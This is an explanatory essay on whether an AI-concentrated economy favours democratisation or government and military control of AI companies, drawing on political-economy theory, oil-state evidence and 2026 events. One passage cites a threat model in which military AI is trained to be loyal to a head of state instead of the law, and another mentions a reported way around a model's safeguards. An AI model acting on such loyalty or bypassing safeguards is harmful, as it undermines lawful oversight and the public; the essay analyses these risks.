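# Does an economy concentrated in technology lead to democratisation or to military control of AI companies?

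## What is the disagreement about?

In a technology-concentrated economy, a few technology companies hold a large and growing share of income, investment and strategic capability. In the 2020s the most important of these companies are those that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some predict that a country that comes to depend on such companies will become more democratic, or stay democratic if it already is. Others predict that its government, and perhaps its army, will take control of the companies.

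The democratic prediction comes from economists' models of elites and voters. In outline it runs as follows:

1. In a technology-rich economy the wealthy own things they can move, such as shares, patents and software, where an older elite owned land or mines.
2. A government that taxes movable wealth too hard drives it abroad, so even a government that poor voters elect will tax it moderately.
3. The wealthy therefore lose less when everyone has the vote.
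4. Since they have less to lose, they put less effort into preventing elections or overturning the results.

The prediction of state control starts from the technology itself:

1. AI models become useful for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning as well as for office work.
2. The state comes to depend on them, or to fear a rival that has better ones.
3. A private company can refuse the state something. It may forbid certain uses, or hold back a model, or release one that officials think dangerous.
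4. A government with courts, a large budget and an army will not put up with such refusals for long in a matter it considers decisive.
5. It therefore acquires the power to decide what the company builds, releases, withholds or supplies. This power is state control, and a government can have it without owning a single share.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* applies this second line of reasoning to the early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the defence department) over military uses of Anthropic's models. It argues that once a model becomes strategically indispensable, the state will probably become less willing to accept a supplier's veto over its use.

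The two arguments rest on conflicting premises, though their conclusions are compatible. A country could hold free elections and also run its AI companies through the defence ministry, or do neither. The argument for democratisation depends on owners being able to leave the country, or at least threaten to. The argument for state control depends on the government being able to stop them, or having no reason to worry if they try. If a government can forbid a company to take its model weights abroad (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computers can run), then much of the wealth in AI is about as mobile as a coal mine. If it can't, it will have to bargain with the owners. The disagreement is therefore largely about a factual question, which is how mobile this wealth is when a determined state wants to keep it.

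The democratic argument also faces a difficulty unrelated to armies. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. If automation broke that link and AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would lose that reason, even in a country that still held elections.

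### Three meanings of "democratisation"

Some of the disagreement is only about what "democratisation" means. The word may mean a change of political regime towards free elections, a wide franchise and accountable rulers. It may mean public control of AI, where citizens can decide how companies build and use the technology, through elected bodies or through votes attached to ownership. Or it may mean only that more people get a share of the profits. The models of elites and voters are about regimes, and the word is best kept for that meaning when used alone. Talk of letting ordinary people "own a piece of AI" is usually about profits, though it is easy to assume that they would also have a say.

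Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 shows that ownership of a company's profits can widen without voting power spreading to the same extent. The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors, meaning private individuals, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. This made the ownership of its profits somewhat wider. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each ordinary share carries one vote, but a company that the seven founders set up holds a single special share with 50.1% of the total voting power on matters put to stockholders generally. That share has no claim on profits, but it lets the founders outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters. A separate trust elects the directors who make up a majority of the board.

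The same filing provides for a class of shares, mainly for business partners, that carry no votes except where the law requires them. If an unelected ruler bought such shares with public money and paid every citizen a yearly dividend from them, the whole population would share in the profits of AI. This would be the third kind of democratisation without the other two, because no citizen would have gained a vote in the state or in the company.

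### Control without ownership

The founders' share separates control from ownership inside a company. Governments can also control a company without owning it, and much of the confusion about "nationalisation" comes from overlooking this. Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. It is the most extreme form of government control, and the lesser forms leave ownership unchanged. The Cairo Review discusses the American cases in the table.

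| Rung | What the government gets | American case or instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Information about safety tests and large computing clusters | An executive order of 2023 |
| Testing before release | Access to a model before the public has it | A voluntary 30-day arrangement under an executive order of June 2026 |
| Priority contracts | Its own orders served ahead of other customers' | The Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 |
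| Veto over release | The power to stop or delay a model | The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Shareholding | A share of profits, and possibly votes or a board seat | The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel |
| Full ownership | The rights of an owner over the whole company | None; a draft Senate bill mentions nationalisation as a possibility |

The case of Fable 5 shows how much power a government can exercise from the middle of the ladder. Anthropic had judged Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, ready for release. The government believed it knew of a way around the model's safeguards and restricted access to it, while Anthropic argued that the problem was too limited to justify such a broad measure. Fortune (2026) describes the restriction as an export control and reports that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue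 against it. The company's ownership did not change. The Cairo Review finds it most significant that nobody could say who had the authority to decide. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised a procedure.

The order of the rungs is only approximate. The Cairo Review itself predicts that the government will gain a say over releases before it gains priority in using computing capacity, which reverses two of them. A higher rung also does not always bring more control, because the ladder measures nearness to ownership, which corresponds only roughly to control. A government that held a tenth of a company in non-voting shares would collect dividends but decide nothing, whereas one with no shares but a veto over releases could keep a product off the market.

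The second prediction had therefore failed for every leading American AI company up to the end of 2026 if the test is a change of owner, but it was already coming true if the test is authority over releases and supplies. The Cairo Review describes formal nationalisation as remote in the United States and soft nationalisation as well under way. Soft nationalisation is the step-by-step growth of state control through contracts, rules, reviews and threats while ownership stays private. Since the prediction is about who decides, authority seems the better test, although it is harder to observe than ownership.

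### Which part of the state?

"The state" covers at least three kinds of controller. Military control is state control by the armed forces or the defence ministry. The Department of War exercises some of this control as a customer that can demand terms and take its business elsewhere. Civilian agencies control companies by other means. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models by agreement with the companies. In practice, military and civilian control can be hard to separate. According to the Cairo Review, the Fable 5 restriction likely involved the National Security Agency as well as the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency does intelligence work but is part of the Department of War.

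A political leader may also act personally. The clearest American example concerns Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies depend on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid a scandal. The board announced on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, between those dates, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him. It mentions no statute, contract or public shareholding as the basis for the request. Five Democratic senators said that Americans deserved to know why the president had intervened.

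These distinctions matter for democracy. When a civilian agency acts under a statute, a legislature can amend the statute and a court can review what the agency did, so this kind of state control may even be a form of public control of AI. A defence ministry in a constitutional state is also subject to law, though secrecy makes its conduct harder to check. When a leader speaks privately to a board of directors, there is much less for the legislature to amend or the courts to review. The danger grows if AI systems are themselves armed. 80,000 Hours considers several routes to a coup, including one in which developers train military AI systems to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the law, so that whoever holds the office could use them against the constitution. No such system is known to exist, but the scenario shows why military control might not amount to control by the president,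 since an army of human officers can refuse an unlawful order.

### How concentrated is the industry?

Both predictions assume that a few companies hold a great deal of economic power. Run rate, a common measure of a fast-growing company's sales, scales revenue from a recent short period, often a month, up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Reuters relayed that report in The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, but could not immediately verify it.

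Both run rates are unaudited, but Anthropic's is less doubtful because the company published it in an offering document, for which it is answerable under securities law. OpenAI's figures come from conflicting leaks. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, but Reuters later reported $50 billion for the same month. Revenue for a completed quarter is a steadier guide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI, citing an unnamed source, and about $17 billion for Anthropic, but notes that the two have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic probably sold more than OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, but nobody outside the companies can state the margin with much confidence.

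Spending on buildings and equipment is roughly ten times larger, and better documented. After their October results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make a combined $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) breaks this down into $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before.

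Anthropic's share sale was the largest initial public offering in history. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Some reports give more than $100 billion because they include a further $26 billion of shares sold privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (WKNO, *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*, 2026). At the offer price, the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Retail investors bought at most a fifth of the public offering, so their shares amounted to at most about 1% of the company.

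The private placements point to a kind of concentration that is not visible in a list of separate companies. Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Its large contracts are with Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and others. Some of these suppliers are also investors in Anthropic, and Google trains competing models.

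The companies are smaller relative to the world economy. Mint quotes a World Bank figure of $118 trillion for gross world product in 2025. Anthropic's run rate is about 0.07% of that, and the capital spending of all four large companies is about 0.6%. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world income. For now, "technology-concentrated" therefore describes investment and strategic capability much better than it describes income. Any argument that relies on AI companies paying most of a country's taxes is about the future.

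These sums do not measure political power, so they do not show whether a company or a government would give way in a dispute. Nvidia has both prevailed and given way while it was among the most valuable companies in the world. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Less than a year later, Nvidia's board changed its mind after pressure from the president.

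The sums also leave out what voters can do. In the midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is some evidence that citizens can still make the industry a political issue, whatever its size, but weaker evidence that they will get to direct it. Before the new Congress had met, some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

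## Why might a technology-rich economy become more democratic?

The argument that movable wealth favours democracy was first made about kings and parliaments. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled a ruler who needs revenue and subjects who can avoid paying it. The ruler may do better to bargain than to seize what he can, because people pay more willingly when the government defers to their wishes on policy. He has to offer more to people whose wealth is movable, because a merchant can sell his goods in another port or stop trading, while a landowner can't hide a field.

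English royal finance changed in much the way the model describes. Rents from the royal estates supplied 60% of Henry II's income in the twelfth century but only 18% of Edward III's in the fourteenth, according to *The Emergence of "Extensive Rule" in England*. Under Edward, customs duties brought in 46%, taxes on the laity 17% and taxes granted by the church 18%. War with France drove the change, and Parliament voted the new taxes to pay for the war.

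French kings made similar demands for the same war, with a different result. The historian Gerald Harriss argues that taxation gave the English parliament a central role, while in France it strengthened local autonomy at first and absolute monarchy later. A need for revenue is evidently not enough to produce a strong parliament. A research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network gives one explanation, which is almost the reverse of Bates and Lien's. The English crown had subdued its local magnates early and drawn them into national finance, so they acquired an interest in the state's ability to tax and in a parliament that could oversee it. On this view, representative government developed because the state could tax the rich, who might never have bothered with a parliament if they could easily have escaped taxation.

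The bargain also gives power to a narrow group. In Bates and Lien's model, particular parts of the private sector gain control over public policy. An AI company that secured a friendly regulator by threatening to move abroad would fit this model well, even though no citizen would have gained a vote. Silve, in *Democratic spillovers*, argues that democratisation happened only where representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile asset. In Latin America, by contrast, concentrated wealth favoured capture, in which companies steer the public bodies meant to direct them. Informal ties between large owners and governments also strengthened autocratic rule there.

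### From bargaining to votes for everyone

Later writers included the poor in their accounts to explain a wide franchise. They started from Meltzer and Richard's 1981 model of redistribution. In that model, a few high incomes pull the average above what the typical voter earns, so the typical voter gains from a tax whose proceeds are shared equally. A wider gap increases that gain and gives the rich a stronger reason to keep the poor from voting.

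In *Empirical Evidence*, a chapter of *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), Boix argues that wealthy elites have less reason to resist democracy when incomes are fairly equal, which keeps their taxes bearable, and when their assets are mobile, which makes them harder to expropriate. Where incomes are very unequal and wealth can't move, he expects the owners to resort to authoritarian rule and the poor to rebel. According to Haggard and Kaufman's summary of his account in *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), repression becomes harder as poor people organise in unions and parties, and the regime changes when a shock weakens the elite or reveals that it is weak.

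Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, explain why a frightened elite would give away the vote when it could simply give away money:

1. The excluded majority occasionally manages to threaten the regime with unrest or revolution.
2. The elite can use force, or it can offer an economic concession.
3. The crowd knows that the elite can withdraw the concession once people have gone home.
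4. The vote is harder to withdraw, because overturning a democracy is costly. Extending the franchise therefore makes the promise of redistribution believable.

The elite concedes democracy only if it expects to lose less that way than through repression. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore predict that most transitions will happen at middling levels of inequality. They expect few in very unequal countries, where the elite fights, and few in very equal ones, where the excluded have little to complain about. The theory also assumes that rulers have reason to fear mass protest, which may depend on whether they need the protesters as workers and soldiers.

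### A worked example

A simple tax model shows the effect of mobility. Suppose the rich make up a share *d* of the population and earn a share *s* of all income, the poor earn the rest, and income is equal within each group. The government taxes all income at one rate, *t*, and pays the proceeds out in equal amounts. Taxation also causes some waste, because people hide income, work less or move their wealth abroad. In the model, this waste equals *k*·*t*²/2 of average income, and *k* is higher when wealth is easier to move.

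If average income is 1, a poor person earns (1 − *s*)/(1 − *d*) before tax. After paying the tax and receiving an equal share of what is left of the proceeds, that person has

(1 − *t*)(1 − *s*)/(1 − *d*) + *t* − *k*·*t*²/2

The poor are the majority, so an elected government chooses the rate that makes this sum as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives

*t* = (*s* − *d*) / (*k*(1 − *d*))

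For a population in which a tenth are rich (*d* = 0.1), the table compares each outcome with having no tax.

| Economy | *s* | *k* | Tax rate the poor choose | Loss to a rich person, as a share of income | Gain to a poor person, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immobile wealth | 0.5 | 1 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Mobile wealth | 0.5 | 4 | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Mobile and highly concentrated wealth | 0.9 | 4 | 22% | 21% | 89% |

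The numbers are illustrative, and the values of *k* are not estimates for any real economy. The lower value of *s* is fairly realistic, because the top tenth of American earners received 47% of pre-tax national income in 2023, according to World Inequality Database figures that Naudé (2025) cites in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*.

Mobility lowers the elite's fear of voters and concentration raises it. If repression cost the rich a fifth of their income, they would fight democracy in the first economy, accept it in the second, and slightly prefer to fight it in the third. Concentration has the stronger effect when the loss is measured in money. Each rich person's loss grows with (*s* − *d*)²/*k*, so doubling the gap between *s* and *d* cancels a fourfold rise in *k*. A rich person in the third economy therefore loses about 1.9 times the average income, the same as in the first. A technology-concentrated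 economy is likely to raise both mobility and concentration, and the theory can't predict which effect will be larger.

In the last column, where wealth is mobile and only moderately concentrated, the vote is worth 4% of income to a poor person, which is too little to make a revolution worthwhile. Mobility makes the elite more willing to concede, but it also gives the majority less reason to demand anything. Acemoglu and Robinson think that elites concede only under threat, so in their view the net effect could go either way.

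### Protection from the ruler

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, the working paper behind their 2014 book, think that the rich have more to fear from autocrats than from poor voters. Autocrats take property, often from people who are growing rich outside the ruling circle, and those people want a regime that can't rob them. The example leaves this out, because in it the rich pay nothing until the poor can vote.

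Their model has three groups: a landed elite that rules, a bourgeoisie that earns a disproportionate share of the income from industry, and the masses. Under autocracy the elite takes a share *t*A of everyone else's income and provides nothing in return. If the bourgeoisie takes power, it sets a tax *t*P that everyone pays, and spends the money on public goods worth *V* to each of its members. A member with income *Y* favours rebellion if

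*p* × [(*t*A − *t*P) × *Y* + *V*] > *c*

where *p* is the chance of winning and *c* the cost of fighting. Industrial growth raises *Y*, so there is more to protect. It also raises *p*, because a richer bourgeoisie is a more dangerous opponent, and *V*, because a larger economy can pay for more public goods. An elite that foresees defeat may give way without a fight.

This reverses the usual prediction about inequality. As industry grows, income inequality and the class that wants protection normally grow too. Ansell and Samuels compare Britain in 1867, the year of a major extension of the franchise, with China in 1880. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has it all, Britain scored 0.51 and China 0.24. China was more equal mainly because nearly everyone was poor, and it had no large middle class to make demands. Unequal landholding,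 by contrast, strengthens the old elite, and Ansell and Samuels agree with Boix that it obstructs democracy.

In Ansell and Samuels's model, the new rich prefer a partial democracy that they control to votes for everyone, because the masses would set a higher tax. They may accept full democracy if they can't win alone. In the preface to the resulting book, *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ansell and Samuels describe regime change as a contest among groups that all earn well above the average.

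The founder of an AI company in an autocracy might want courts and elections for this reason. But the bourgeoisie in the model has a real chance of defeating the state, and a few founders and their shareholders may not. Rulers can also bring the new rich into the ruling party, as China's Communist Party did when it admitted private entrepreneurs. Mobility makes democracy cheaper for the rich in Boix's theory, but in this model it gives them less reason to fight for democracy, because owners who can leave or move their assets abroad have less need to reform the government at home. Silve notes an older argument of this kind, from Cardoso and Faletto (1979), that an economy open to capital flows can help an elite strengthen its hold on power.

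### How much of an AI company can leave?

Some of an AI company's assets are much easier to move than others. Model weights are the easiest, because they are a computer file that someone could send abroad over a fast connection or carry on a few drives. But a government that seizes the company's servers can keep running the model after the owners flee with a copy, whereas a king loses the silver that a merchant ships abroad. The state therefore loses less from flight than the theory assumes, at least until newer models make the old weights obsolete.

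Companies need researchers and engineers to make newer models, and these people can leave the country and cannot be copied by a government. This probably makes them a company's best bargaining asset. They may not leave, however, since emigrating requires a visa and often a willing family, and a team that leaves needs computing capacity in its new country.

Ownership is harder to classify. An investor can sell a share in seconds, and a group of companies can often book its profits in a country with low taxes on income from patents and software. But a share is a claim on a company that exists under one country's law, so that country's government has some power over the share wherever its owner lives.

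Data centres can't move, and they absorb much of what the large technology companies invest. The chips inside them are portable in principle, but they work in clusters of many thousands, with special cooling and networks, and customs officers can stop a shipment of that size. Power stations and grid connections are as fixed as farmland. A company that rents its computing owns few of these things but still depends on them.

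An AI company's assets are worth most in combination. Model weights generate no revenue without chips to run them, and the chips need electricity, so the company as a whole is less mobile than its most mobile parts. It can carry out a threat to leave only if another country has spare computing capacity and is willing to take it in.

*k* is high before a company builds a data centre, because it can still choose among countries, and low afterwards, because it can't get its money out again. A government will therefore be tempted to promise light taxes and raise them once the data centre is built. Investors who foresee this will want a promise that the government can't easily break, just as Acemoglu and Robinson's crowd does. Courts and a legislature that the ruler can't overrule can provide such a promise. The case for democracy as protection could therefore apply even to wealth that can't move,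 provided that the state needs its owners to keep investing.

### What happened when countries democratised

Haggard and Kaufman checked whether transitions to democracy happened in the way described by Boix and by Acemoglu and Robinson. They reconstructed who did what in each transition to democracy and each return to authoritarian rule between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets. Even on what they call an extremely generous definition, conflict between rich and poor over distribution was behind only 55–58% of the transitions to democracy. The share fell to 47.9% when they required a higher democracy score to count a case as a transition, and to 42.1% when they raised the required score again.

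Foreign powers were decisive in some of the other transitions. In some countries the elite split, and one faction saw an advantage in opening up the system. Elsewhere the rulers left without much popular pressure because they expected to shape the new institutions to protect their property. Albertus and Menaldo observe in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* that many recent democracies, including South Africa, have high inequality and budgets tilted away from education and other public goods. An elite that can write the constitution may have little to fear from voters even if all its wealth is in land.

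Inequality did not have the expected effect either. The theory predicts that elites in very unequal countries will choose repression, but about 30% of the transitions took place in the most unequal third of countries, and distributive conflict drove a substantial majority of these. The study therefore weakens the theory's claims that pressure from the poor normally brings about democracy and that great inequality prevents it, though neither finding concerns mobility.

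Acemoglu and Robinson, with Naidu and Restrepo (2015), later used data that follow countries over time and found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income, but found no robust effect on inequality. The rich are therefore right to expect a larger tax bill, as in the worked example. The assumption that the money flows from rich to poor is weaker, since a government can spend it on things that benefit the middle class or the rich themselves. The paper also found some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratisation in economies that have already shifted away from farming. A technology-concentrated economy has normally made this shift, so its elite may have less to lose from democracy than the tax model implies, whether or not its wealth can move.

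Ansell and Samuels' statistical tests support their theory, though some results are weak. Using data from 1850 to 1993, they estimated the chance that an autocracy would become democratic in a given year. Moving from a very low level of income inequality to a very high one (the 3rd to the 97th percentile) made this four to six times more likely. A similar rise in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely. Both effects lost statistical significance in the strictest version, which controlled for fixed differences between both countries and years. In a second dataset, covering 1955 to 2004, the effect of income inequality was weaker, and that of rural inequality was not significant on the simple measure of democracy. The Gini index also can't distinguish a rising middle class from a handful of billionaires. Britain had a rising middle class in 1867, but an AI economy might produce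 only the billionaires, and these figures contain no evidence that billionaires alone would have the same effect.

The claim that mobile assets make elites more willing to accept democracy matters most for AI, but it has the weakest evidence. Boix tried to measure the effect of asset mobility using data from 1850 to 1990. Ansell and Samuels reply that no convincing country-level measure of asset mobility exists, and that neither Boix nor Acemoglu and Robinson really tested the claim. Ansell and Samuels still think it may be correct.

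### Democracies that already exist

Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the United States was a democracy long before they existed. The question there is whether democracy will last, which the theory explains less well. Both Boix, and Acemoglu and Robinson, expect very unequal democracies to break down because the rich have a motive to overthrow them. Haggard and Kaufman found that less than a third of the returns to authoritarian rule fitted this pattern. More often, factions of the army overthrew the government in conflicts that cut across class or took place within the elite, and in several countries the new ruler was a populist who promised more redistribution. Ansell and Samuels found that income inequality had no significant effect on whether democracies broke down. A wealthy class that already has legal protection may see no reason to risk it by overthrowing democracy,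 but it may not defend everyone else's rights either.

Carreras Timoneda argues in *Dictatorship in Times of Democracy* that democracy breaks down when less productive industries try to control the state and live off it instead of investing, which creates an opening for a strongman. If he is right, people in a country with a few very productive AI companies should worry about its less productive industries at least as much as about those companies.

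Naudé thinks the danger to democracy comes from the technology elite itself. Technology billionaires rose from 3% of all billionaires in 2001 to over 13% in 2024. Over the past decade, the average democracy score of the ten countries with the most billionaires fell while the number of billionaires grew. He attributes this to the political influence that owners gain through digital platforms and surveillance. The correlation is weak evidence for his claim, because many other things changed in those years and the average is weighted by population, so India and China account for most of it. Germany and Canada, also among the ten, remained stable democracies. Naudé suggests this is because their fortunes are older and lie more in industry, finance and retail. Boix's theory implies the opposite, since factories and shops are harder to move than software, but two countries are too few to show which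 explanation is right.

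## Does that argument survive if machines replace workers and soldiers?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites concede the vote because they fear an uprising, and they fear it partly because they depend on the people who would take part. Strikers can stop production, taxpayers can withhold money, and conscripts may refuse to fire on their neighbours. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end a state's need for its citizens' taxes, work and military service. It would then hardly matter how much democracy cost the rich, because nobody could force them to accept it.

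Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence that people have over a state. Voting is explicit influence. People also have implicit influence, because a state that depends on them has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, whatever its constitution says. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. Implicit influence may be the more important kind, they think, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI could weaken it in several areas:

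- **Taxes.** If AI systems do most of the work, the government lives on taxes on their profits and gains little from educating its citizens.
- **Administration and law.** Human officials and judges use discretion when they apply a rule. Machines might not, and they might write laws that few people could understand.
- **Force.** Soldiers and police can overthrow a government, stand aside while others do so, or refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would not, and AI surveillance might allow a government to stop a protest before it began.

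This could happen without a coup. Elections could continue while the government had less and less to lose by ignoring voters or taking away their rights.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), makes the same argument as 80,000 Hours about governments' selfish reasons to look after their citizens. Drago and Laine extend it to companies and add that AI would make it harder for people to remove those in power. They call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists associate with oil and minerals. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and bureaucracy, and has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out.

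A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would give the state power over citizens who depend on the payments and no longer have any influence over it. Drago and Laine add that a country that spent its AI revenue this way could fall behind its rivals. Pensioners are an imperfect counterexample to both arguments. Most of them no longer work and none will be called up to fight, yet democracies spend heavily on them, in large part because they vote. But they did work once, and their working children would object if the state abandoned them, so they are not an example of a population that nobody needs.

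The steps of the argument have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| States have depended on citizens for taxes, work and soldiers | Public budgets and military history | Evidence |
| This dependence led rulers to grant rights | Histories of European states, including one by Tilly (1990) that Kulveit and colleagues cite | Evidence, but contested |
| States that live on oil are less likely to democratise | Statistical comparisons of countries | Evidence, but contested |
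| A state that lived on AI would behave like one that lives on oil | Similar incentives | Analogy |
| AI will replace most workers, officials and soldiers | Progress in AI so far | Forecast |
| Citizens could then no longer force concessions | Expected advances in surveillance and weapons | Forecast |

Drago and Laine accept that incentives do not determine what a society will do, since cultures and institutions are slow to change, but they think incentives usually prevail in the long run.

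### How much could a government still raise from wages?

A formula by Korinek and Lockwood, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce, gives the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of national income:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable labour income shrinks in response to tax. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *ε* is 0.5. When capital takes 40% of income, roughly its share in the United States, the ceiling is 46% of national income. It falls to 18% when capital takes 80%, and to 5% when capital takes 95%. Workers would therefore remain a useful source of revenue until quite late in the process, though no longer the main one.

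The government would then have to collect from AI companies or their customers. Because companies can book their profits in low-tax countries, Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models, which countries would collect where people use a model and not where a company hosts it. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes.)

The objection conflicts with the case for mobile wealth, because a government can live on AI companies' profits only if it can tax them heavily, and then their wealth isn't very mobile. If the companies can escape taxation, the government still needs money from its citizens. But it could lose both sources of revenue if machines replaced wage earners and the machines' owners moved the profits abroad. It would then depend on the owners, and the danger would come from them rather than from a self-sufficient state.

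### The evidence from oil

A rentier state lives on income from a resource instead of taxes on its working citizens. Beblawi's standard definition has three parts: the income comes from abroad, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people take part in producing it. AI companies already fit the last part, since they employ few people relative to their revenue. They fit the others less well, because they have many customers at home and their customers pay the companies, not the government.

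Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim that such states are less democratic. He scored how democratic 113 countries were between 1971 and 1997, from 0 to 10, and estimated how the score varied with fuel exports as a share of national income five years earlier. He allowed for average income, the country's previous regime, its Muslim population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and yields little income that a state can easily seize.

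Ross also tested why oil might hinder democracy. Higher personal and corporate taxes went with more democracy, and adding them to the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, which suggests that light taxation explains only a small part of it. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, and Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever produced demands for democracy. The evidence that repression explains the effect of oil was weaker still. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but they did not employ a larger share of their workers as soldiers.

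These results come mostly from differences between countries. Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides its oil, and some unmeasured difference might explain both the oil revenue and the regime. Country fixed effects, which Ansell and Samuels used in their strictest test, reduce this problem by controlling for lasting differences between countries. Ross reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he added them.

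Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, centred their criticism on this problem. They collected data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. In their main model, which covered 163 countries and included fixed effects for country and year, they found no harmful effect of oil. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. Resource wealth and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight of them, rose together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26.

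Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They object that a country's own history can't show what would have happened without oil. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster. They also point out that most of the two centuries contain little information about oil. No country produced $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. When they divided the record by period, a gap appeared only at the end:

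| Period | Yearly chance of a transition to democracy, countries below $100 of oil per person | Countries above $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At these rates, a country without much oil had a 56% chance of at least one transition over the 22 years of the last period, compared with 29% for an oil producer. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own model, including its fixed effects, and changed it only to let the effect of oil shift around 1980.

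The size of the effect is less certain. In one version of the model, a $2,618 rise in oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the rise came in 1980, and 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because the model includes democracies, where other studies found no average effect. Even so, oil seems to be one influence among many, and it mainly kept existing autocracies from joining a wave of democratisation elsewhere. This finding is weaker than the claim that a state will take rights away once it stops needing taxpayers.

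### Who collects the money?

Andersen and Ross think a change in who received the income from oil explains the timing. Oil's value alone can't explain it, because oil had been valuable long before 1980. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the companies' assets, most often in 1973–1976. According to a study Andersen and Ross cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rulers could use the money to keep taxes low and fund patronage, and could hide much of it in the accounts of national oil companies.

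Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove this explanation because the data on nationalisation are too poor. Rising oil prices could also explain the timing. Prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, so governments gained a larger share of a much larger sum, and the two effects are hard to separate. Jones Luong and Weinthal's 2010 study of the former Soviet republics, which Andersen and Ross cite, used different evidence and reached a similar conclusion, that oil wealth does harm only where the government dominates the industry.

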